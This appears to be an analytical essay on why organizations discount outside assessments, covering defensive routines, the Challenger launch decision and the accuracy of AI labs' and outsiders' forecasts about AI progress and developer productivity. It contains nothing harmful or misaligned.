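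Antons and Piller (2015) treated not-invented-here syndrome as an attitude toward knowledge that comes from elsewhere, such as another organization or another part of the world. On this view, employees have the syndrome if they reject an outside idea because of where it came from, rather than because they found a flaw in it. This resembles the distinction between discounting an outside assessment and disagreeing with it. The distinction is hard to observe, since people who dislike an idea's origin can usually find a flaw in the idea. Managers and researchers cite many examples of the syndrome, but there is little systematic evidence about its causes or the harm it does.

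### When managers prefer outsiders

Companies also pay consultants for advice their own staff have already given, and copy competitors while ignoring their own laboratories. Menon and Pfeffer (2003) studied two such cases in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*.

Fresh Choice, a salad buffet chain, admired a small rival called Zoopa. It copied Zoopa's restaurant design and hiring approach, and in 1997 it bought Zoopa, partly for its ideas. Fresh Choice's managers then lost interest in those ideas. They concentrated on cutting Zoopa's costs and complained about waste in its kitchens. Within three months, all three Zoopa general managers who had joined Fresh Choice were gone.

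Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory developed a web service for printing, summarizing and translating documents, but by 1999 Xerox had stopped funding it. When an outside company, Impresse, offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to consider a partnership or a purchase.

Menon and Pfeffer explain the preference for competitors' ideas partly by competition for status. Adopting a colleague's idea strengthens a rival for promotion, while adopting a competitor's idea makes a manager look alert. They asked 110 business students to award bonuses of up to $100 to two hypothetical hotel managers with similar results. The students gave an average of $57 to the manager who had learned from a competitor and $42 to the one who had learned from another hotel in the same chain. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) reports later experiments in which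 people expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's, and valued it less as a result. The effect weakened when participants had first affirmed their own worth.

The other explanation is that insiders' work is easier to inspect. Xerox's executives knew that the laboratory's software had a poor interface and lacked basic functions, but they saw only Impresse's finished presentation.

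These cases do not prove that the managers were wrong. By the time Xerox looked at Impresse, investors had backed it and the market for such services was clearer. The laboratory's prototype could not have provided that information years earlier. The chief scientist of the Palo Alto laboratory, who had reason to regret the decision, also suggested the project as a case. The change in attitude at Fresh Choice could be an ordinary result of a merger, although Zoopa's managers said the takeover had begun well.

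Menon and Pfeffer's findings are compatible with egocentric discounting because their outsiders offered something different from the advice in judge-adviser experiments. Managers at Fresh Choice and Xerox could adopt ideas from Zoopa and Impresse, respectively, and take credit for them without admitting a mistake. In a judge-adviser experiment, the judge has already committed to an answer, and the advice implies that it is wrong. Managers are therefore likely to welcome outside ideas that they sought and can gain status by using, and to resist outsiders who contradict a judgment they have already made. They are likely to resist an outside assessment of their company's own project for the same reason, unless their real opponents are inside the company. For example, a manager who has been arguing for a later launch may be glad when a consultant recommends one.

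### How far the laboratory results apply to firms

Most judge-adviser experiments are much simpler than a real consultation. Judges dealt with advisers through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples and met them in person in only two. Advisers typically gave a number without reasons. One common explanation of egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. If that is right, a detailed report from an outsider should have more influence than an anonymous number on a screen. However, firms also have defensive routines, habits that spare their members embarrassment, and there is little risk of embarrassment in an experiment that asks about jars of coins.

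In real life, advisers may also have something to sell. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but argues that their habits come from a world in which trusting too readily can be very harmful. A firm may be sensible to halve the weight it gives to a consultant who hopes for a follow-up contract. The argument is weaker when the adviser gains nothing from a particular answer.

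A firm may also know more than the outsider. If the firm's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 month, the outsider's have a standard deviation of 3 months, and neither is biased, the firm should give the outsider's prediction a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. It would then be right to move only a tenth of the way toward that prediction, but an observer might accuse it of not listening.

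Many decisions in firms are choices between acting and not acting, which can hide how much weight the firm gave to advice. Suppose a company will delay a product if it expects more than 16 serious faults. Its engineers expect 10 and an outside reviewer expects 20. If the company gives both estimates equal weight, it will expect 15 and launch on schedule. It would also have launched on schedule if it had ignored the reviewer, so the reviewer can't tell from the launch whether the company used the advice.

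To calculate how much weight a firm gave to outside advice, an observer needs the firm's estimate before the advice, the advice itself and the firm's estimate afterward. To judge whether that weight was too low, the observer also needs the outcomes of enough similar forecasts to compare the firm's accuracy with the adviser's. Experimenters routinely collect all of this, but firms often make their first estimate in private and publish only the final one, which already reflects any influence the advice had.

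## What happens inside an organization when an outside assessment threatens it?

An outside assessment often passes through several levels of staff before it reaches anyone who can act on it. At each level, somebody may soften or leave out a finding that could embarrass them or stop their project.

### Defensive routines

The best-known account comes from Chris Argyris, a professor of organizational behavior at Harvard, and his collaborator Donald Schön. Their *Organizational Learning II* (1996) defines defensive routines as actions and policies that protect people from embarrassment or threat and also prevent anyone from finding and correcting the cause. Tact about a colleague's mistake is not a defensive routine if the colleague still learns of the mistake and fixes it.

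A routine begins with a mixed message. In Argyris and Schön's example, a chief executive tells subordinates to innovate and take risks but to stay out of trouble, as if these instructions didn't conflict. The subordinates notice the conflict but treat it as undiscussable, because asking about it would suggest that the boss is confused. They also don't mention that the subject is closed, since that would be just as embarrassing.

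Suppose a director tells a product team that outside reviewers should have full access and that the launch date can't move. The reviewers find a serious fault. A manager who wants to follow both instructions reports that the fault is "under investigation", and nobody asks what finding would delay the launch. The director can then truthfully say that no one objected to launching.

*The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (Argyris, 1982) mentions a real company where managers at all levels reworded their reports to avoid upsetting top management and to protect themselves. The error they were describing eventually cost millions of dollars and led the company to close major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about the error several years earlier and could have predicted the consequences then.

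Most of Argyris's evidence comes from a seminar exercise he ran with 27 groups, just under 1,000 people in all. Participants read what a senior executive, Y, had said when telling an older officer, X, that his work was below standard. They then wrote out how they would tell Y what they thought of his approach. One group, the 15 top officers of a large corporation, found Y blunt, controlling and uninterested in X's side. Five of them wrote scripts that told Y so directly. The other ten wrote leading questions meant to make Y see his errors. Argyris concluded that all 15 had unknowingly treated Y in much the way they criticized him for treating X.

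Argyris and Schön found that technical subjects were no less prone to this, though they had hoped otherwise because people can check technical claims. In one case, a manager doubted a subordinate's claim that his group couldn't test its software until another group had finished. A technical test could have settled the matter, but the manager never asked for one. He privately believed the subordinate was avoiding responsibility, but he argued about disk space instead of saying so.

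The exercise shows how badly people deliver unwelcome judgments even when they have time to prepare. It is weaker evidence for the whole theory, because Argyris interpreted the scripts himself and the participants wrote imaginary conversations, including Y's replies. Argyris and Schön also report that close to 99 percent of the people they studied behave this way when they face threat or embarrassment, and a habit that common can't explain why some organizations correct their errors and others don't.

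### What threats do to information and control

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organizations rigid in similar ways. In their theory, they take in less information through fewer channels, control moves to fewer people higher up, and they fall back on the response they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999) explain in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity* that the theory defines a threat as an event people expect to harm their vital interests, so a harsh evaluation that no customer or regulator will ever read would hardly qualify.

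Rigidity can help in a familiar emergency, where a crew does well to follow its drill and obey one commander. But when the problem is unfamiliar, the practiced response may be wrong, and the few people now in charge may not include anyone who understands what the outsider found.

Staw and his colleagues based their argument on earlier research and collected no new data. A later test, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats had the predicted effects on what organizations did, but opportunities did not. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the literature and asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and in what circumstances. The evidence doesn't yet justify assuming that a company will become rigid whenever it receives a bad evaluation.

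### Changing the yardstick

Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia pointed out in a 2012 article, *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback*, that managers who miss a target can change what they compare their results with. They may decide that another goal mattered more, restate the goal in vaguer terms, or compare the result with something worse that might have happened. The result then looks satisfactory, so nobody looks for improvements, as theories of how organizations learn usually assume managers will.

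Suppose a company promised a product with an error rate below 1 percent, and an outside laboratory measures 3 percent. The managers could point to strong sales, say that the aim was always a "useful" product, or note that a rushed design would have reached 6 percent. All three statements may be true, but none of them addresses whether the product meets the promised error rate.

The 2012 article is theoretical and has no data of its own. Audia later helped test a related idea, that managers compare their companies with ones that make their own look good. *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) includes a study in which the researchers prompted some participants to feel good about themselves and others to assess themselves accurately. The first group was more likely to choose comparison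 organizations that performed worse and were less similar to their own. However, most managers do choose similar organizations, according to a summary of the research in IESE Insight, a business school magazine.

An organization with many goals can more easily change how it measures its success. In *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Audia warns that too many goals can make corporations less accountable. A company with one goal and an even chance of meeting it fails half the time, but if it has five such goals, each independent of the others, it meets at least one 97 percent of the time.

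### When denial spreads

Softened reports can keep leaders from hearing bad news, but sometimes everyone in an organization has heard it and carries on anyway. *Groupthink* (2013), by the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou, offers a mathematical model to explain this. The model assumes that people care about how the future looks to them while they wait, as well as how it turns out.

In the model, the members of a joint project all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. Each member decides whether to keep working, which takes effort *c*. If everyone keeps working, each of them eventually receives θ_H after good news or θ_L after bad news. A fraction α of a member's result depends on her own work, and the remaining 1 − α on everyone else's. In the meantime, she puts weight *s* on hope or dread.

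After bad news, a member can face it and stop working, or deny it, stay hopeful and keep working. Her choice depends partly on what her colleagues do. If continuing makes things worse (θ_L is negative), colleagues in denial add to the losses she must expect if she accepts the news. This makes denial more attractive to her, so it spreads. If continuing still does some good (θ_L is positive), her colleagues' optimism improves her prospects and makes the bad news easier to face. Bénabou uses this difference to distinguish harmful groupthink from useful morale.

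If θ_L is negative, there are values of *s* at which a group can settle into either realism or denial, provided that

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The right side is the loss a member suffers from everyone else's denial. The left side is the gap between the good and bad outcomes, multiplied by the chance of bad news. Frequent bad news works against collective denial because members who know they always remember the news as good can't put much trust in that memory if the news is often bad.

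For a small example, let *q* be 0.9, θ_H be 10, θ_L be −10, α be 0.5, *c* be 1 and *s* be 0.5, and ignore discounting and any direct cost of denial. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds. One member's total payoff after bad news is then:

| | Everyone else faces the news | Everyone else denies it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −7.5 |
| She denies it | −1 | −7 |

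If everyone else denies the news and she faces it, she loses 5 from their work and another 2.5 from dreading that loss, for a total of −7.5. If she joins them, she loses 10 in the end and another 1 through her effort. But while she waits, she believes there is a 90 percent chance of success, so she expects a result of 8, and that hope counts at half weight, adding 4. Her total is −7, slightly better than facing the truth alone. If everyone else faces the news, she does better by facing it too. The group therefore ends up with either 0 each or −7 each, and in the second case no member can do better by changing her mind alone.

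When α is 0.9, the members depend much less on one another, the right side falls to 1, and only one outcome is possible. The range of outcomes also depends on *s*, the weight on hope. At the original α, both outcomes are possible only when *s* is between about 0.46 and 0.60. Everyone faces the news when *s* is below that range and denies it when *s* is above.

Bénabou also shows that denial tends to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a worker may lose her job if the manager ignores a warning, while the manager loses little if the worker is too enthusiastic. He also explains why people might want to protect dissenters in advance but refuse to listen to them later. Before any news arrives, all members would gain from a rule that makes bad news hard to suppress, because denial lowers their average payoff when θ_L, the project's return in the bad state, is negative. Once they have committed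 to the project, a dissenter only spoils their hopes.

The model proves that collective denial could arise among people who each respond sensibly to their own feelings, but it does not show how often this happens. Bénabou cited experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their IQ rank, and less than after good news. He also cited a study which found that, during the American housing bubble, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. This suggests that the managers believed in what they were selling. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated beliefs across a whole firm or market.

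### The Challenger accident

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas had leaked through. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol had built the boosters.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

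The estimates for the main engines alone, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, were just as far apart:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The independent engineer was the most pessimistic. The engineers disagreed widely, though, and the views of those at the manufacturer were much closer to management's than to those of the Marshall engineers.

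NASA also had an outside view available. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crews, and that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. NASA could hardly justify a figure about a thousand times lower without evidence from crewed flights, even if it was reasonable to reject a reference class that didn't fit. Its own engineers judged the risk to be far higher than NASA's figure.

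The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 percent.

Thiokol's engineers had warned about the joint in particular. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from a cold launch in January 1985 and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals. In a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he asked for a team to work on the problem and warned that otherwise "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes how, on the evening before Challenger's launch, with a low of 18°F forecast, he and his colleagues persuaded their managers to advise NASA not to launch below 53°F. During a conference call with NASA, the managers conferred privately and then reversed that advice. In *Ethical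 Decisions*, Boisjoly called this private discussion unethical.

The people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about Thiokol's original written advice, or that its engineers still objected. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. In another chapter, *An Accident Rooted in History*, the commission found that NASA had minimized the joint's problems in briefings and reports to management as those problems grew worse. Argyris saw managers at a company soften their reports in a similar way, but here the commission could compare what engineers had written with what senior managers had heard.

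### How a fault becomes normal

Silence is only part of the explanation, because many people at NASA and Thiokol knew about the O-ring problem and often discussed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied their records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and described a process she called the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back with damage that its design did not allow for, engineers analyzed it and concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety. Managers then formally accepted the risk. As the next flights returned safely, people came to expect such damage, and only something worse would have alarmed them. On Vaughan's account, people were following the agency's procedures, and nobody had to lie or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

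Feynman reports that on one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is an allowance for loads beyond the expected ones. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

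Feynman found the same drift in the main engines, whose turbine blades tended to crack. NASA originally certified a part for a certain running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. It later set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds, the earliest time at which it had seen cracks, giving up the twofold margin. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure, but some argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew enough to be sure.

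The managers' motives remain uncertain. Feynman thought they might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, or sincerely believed in it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Vaughan's account best fits the people who worked on the joint, whose reviews recorded both the damage and the reasons for accepting it. Argyris's account better fits the decision-makers above them, who had not heard about the engineers' objections.

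### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today knows that he was right. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Vaughan argued that the warnings about the O-rings had looked much weaker at the time, mixed in with reassuring results and routine problems. The engineers' case the night before the launch also had a gap, because they argued that cold was the danger, but gas had blown past the seals on a launch at 75°F too.

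Warnings can be sound even if most of them turn out to be wrong. Suppose that 1 launch in 100 ends in disaster, and that engineers object before every disaster and before a fifth of the safe launches. In 10,000 launches, they would object 2,080 times, and disaster would follow 100 of those objections, or about 5 percent. Managers who always overruled the engineers would feel vindicated about 95 percent of the time, but investigators would later find a clear warning before every disaster.

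This objection is a good reason not to infer negligence from the existence of a warning, but it doesn't excuse the launch. The engineers did not have to be certain, because a 5 percent chance of killing the crew would have been reason enough to wait for a warmer day. Better evidence was also available that night. The engineers' comparison left out the flights with no damage. Including them would have shown that all four launches below 65°F had damaged the O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

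Feynman's study of the main engines also partly answers the objection. He wanted to find out whether the weaknesses behind the booster problem were more general, so he examined a part that had not failed, and he found a similar relaxation of standards. He still knew about the accident when he looked, but he could not have chosen the engines for having caused it.

### Signs an observer can check

An observer of an organization today has no accident to work back from and usually can't see its private deliberations. But some effects of defensiveness on information are visible from outside. Argyris and Schön list properties that keep people from correcting errors, including vagueness, untestable claims, withheld information and subjects nobody may discuss. Their list, the research on yardsticks and the Challenger record together suggest several signs to look for.

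| What to check | Reasoned disagreement | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | A written answer to each main finding | No reply, or a reply to a weaker claim |
| Yardstick | The standard set before the result, or a change with reasons that apply to good results too | A new standard that appears after a bad result and turns it into a pass |
| Follow-up | Equal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome answers | Checks only on unwelcome answers |
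| Test | A stated result that would change the organization's mind | No result that would count against it |
| Route | Decision-makers read the critic's own words | They read only a summary by the people criticized |
| Record | The organization notes where it was wrong before | Every past error was a special case |

No one has tested whether these signs together identify the organizations that turn out to be wrong. Each also has innocent explanations. A company may leave a finding unanswered because it is trivial or because a public answer would reveal a security flaw. It may change a standard because it has learned that the old one measured the wrong thing. A single sign proves little, though several that all favor the organization are less likely to have innocent explanations. An organization can also respond defensively and still be right about the disputed question.

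Selective follow-up is the easiest of these to mistake for diligence, because every check may be honest and every correction accurate. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether a product is dangerous. Ten believe it is and ten believe it isn't, but two on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer, so the count is still ten to ten. The company then interviews only the ten who answered "dangerous" and corrects the two mistaken answers among them. It now reports that eight engineers think the product is dangerous and twelve don't. If it had interviewed all 20, it would have corrected four answers and the count would have stayed at ten to ten.

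## Who has judged AI systems more accurately, the labs or outsiders?

An AI lab discounts an outsider's judgment when it gives that judgment less weight than it deserves, which depends on how accurate each side is. Nobody has a long series of questions that a lab and an outsider both answered. The record consists of a few dated forecasts from each side, mostly about different things, and more evidence on how well people judge the effect of AI on their own work.

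### Two forecasts from the labs

The best-known lab forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said of a world in which AI writes 90 percent of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," and added that in twelve months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code." The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

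Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but if he meant the world's, his forecast was far too high. In early 2026, METR (2026) attributed about 4 percent of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure excludes other AI tools and AI-written code that programmers saved under their own names. Still, AI's total share would have to be more than twenty times that figure for the forecast to hold.

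If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, he was much closer. In October 2025 he said the 90 percent figure had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent, so his October claim probably held for some teams and not others. He was right about the direction and, for his own company, at most some months early. He was wrong to expect the rest of the world to change as quickly, and an AI lab has no special information about that.

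In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). He said it would run on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach the goal. Such a system is hard to define. About six months before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as one to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to Hvylya's report on his interview in MIT Technology Review.

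On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an AI research intern "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also noted that the metrics were OpenAI's own. The announcement defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length matches Pachocki's definition, so OpenAI did not replace its standard at the last moment. But "well-defined" and "under human direction" make the goal easier to meet than his wording did.

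Most of the figures OpenAI published measure how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. The evidence on results is more mixed. Agents succeeded increasingly often between January and July, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since a human intern needs guidance too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

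OpenAI therefore met its target on a definition it controlled, with no outside check. Even if an independent judge agreed, the result would be weaker evidence of OpenAI's forecasting skill than it seems, because a company can move people and chips toward a target as the date approaches. Amodei, by contrast, could do little to make programmers at other companies adopt AI.

### What outside forecasters expected

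Outsiders have mostly made the opposite error. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The questions included how AI would perform by mid-2025 on three standard tests and when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute scored these forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

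| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent.

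The four misses in one direction are less damning than they look because they are not independent. Language models became good at reasoning sooner than expected, and that one surprise could have caused all four. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI, but their general skill did not prevent the misses on AI.

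A second panel by the institute, on biological risk, made a similar mistake. In late 2024 and early 2025, most of its experts expected that no AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which had built the test, then ran a comparison. It indicated that an OpenAI model had matched such a team by April 2025, either before the experts made their forecasts or within months afterward.

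Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The combined forecast went from roughly 50 years away in 2020 to roughly five years away in early 2025, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. But a forecaster who uses all available information should, over time, move the date later about as much as earlier, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first forecasts were too late.

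*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is an exception among outside forecasts because its early predictions overestimated progress. It describes, almost month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI agents would solve 85 percent of the problems on a standard software test by mid-2025, but the best published result that summer was around 75 percent.

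By November 2026 the comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that the latest evidence, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and she included *AI 2027* among those projections. A scenario can thus be too fast on one measure, such as test scores, and too slow on another, such as the speed of research inside a company. In 2025 outsiders could observe only the test scores.

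### The developers who thought they were faster

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up research is to ask the people doing it. METR tested how reliable their answers are in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on the open-source projects in the study, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on those projects anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, so that any consistent difference between the two sets of tasks would be due to the tools.

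Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. METR also asked outside experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers come to:

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
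|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterward | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers and the outside experts were wrong in the same direction, but the experts were further off. The developers knew their own projects, which were large and complicated, while the experts may have relied on a general impression of what AI tools could do. Still, the developers learned very little from doing the work. After months of using the tools, they had moved their estimate only 4 minutes closer to the actual result, which was 43 minutes from their first guess.

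The trial was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in task time with AI ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the tools may have made almost no difference. It is more certain that the developers misjudged the effect than that the tools slowed them down, because even if tasks took only 2 percent longer, a developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20 percent was off by 22 percentage points.

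The result also dated quickly. Platformer pointed out that such studies lag far behind the technology, and that the developers had mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models that were soon out of date. Joel Becker, who worked on the trial, discussed it in a talk for AI Engineer alongside METR's tests of which tasks AI can complete on its own. Those tests were showing rapid progress at the same time. An AI can pass a well-specified test and still slow down an expert who has to explain a messy project to it and correct its output.

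### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

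METR judged the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can make a trial greatly understate how much time it saves. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and a sixth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first five, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent, which is accurate for those tasks. Over all six, AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 47, a saving of 33 percent.

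Another problem was that METR had lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR therefore thought that the true saving was probably larger than the measured one, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were only weak evidence of how much faster. Developers who turned down paid work to avoid working without AI evidently valued it, though the developers in the first trial also thought their tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

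### Value is not the same as speed

Experiments had become harder to run, so METR went back to asking people, but more carefully. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

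AI can speed up work more than it increases the value of the output, because people use it for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week and produces what would have taken 120 hours without AI. She is three times as fast. But if half of that output consists of data displays worth a quarter as much per hour as her main work, the total is worth as much as 60 + 15 = 75 hours of her main work, or about 1.9 times what she used to produce in a week.

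The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in March 2025. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be correct, but the developers in the trial would probably have given a similar estimate.

METR had several reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR leaned weakly toward thinking this knowledge had made their answers more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious. METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2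 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

A method that relies less on people's impressions gave an even wider range of estimates. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times. The estimates covered only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI, including some they would never have done by hand, and METR thought the true gain in productivity was much lower.

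### Twelve times faster at one's own work

Anthropic's employees have reported larger productivity gains from AI than METR's respondents. In a company survey in March 2026, the median employee reported producing 4 times as much with AI as without it. Two outsiders then tried to estimate the true figure.

The first was *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Its best guess, made with low confidence, was that Anthropic's staff would have to work 1.55 times as fast without AI to get the same research done. The essay also suggested that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it in detail believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, the survey result did not represent the best judgment inside the company.

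Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from a number that Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Since researchers do more than write code, Kwa used a standard formula from economics, in which total output is

*Y* = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was one half and AI helped with nothing else, 8 times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8 times, as productive.

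That estimate assumes that a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line of human code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the figure is very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code, and a productivity gain of about 2.1 times. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the gain could fall slightly below 2. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, which is between the employees' answer and Redwood's.

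Other data from Anthropic support the direction of these estimates. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. These activity records are more reliable than impressions, but they don't show how much the additional output was worth. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken non-technical staff half the working week.

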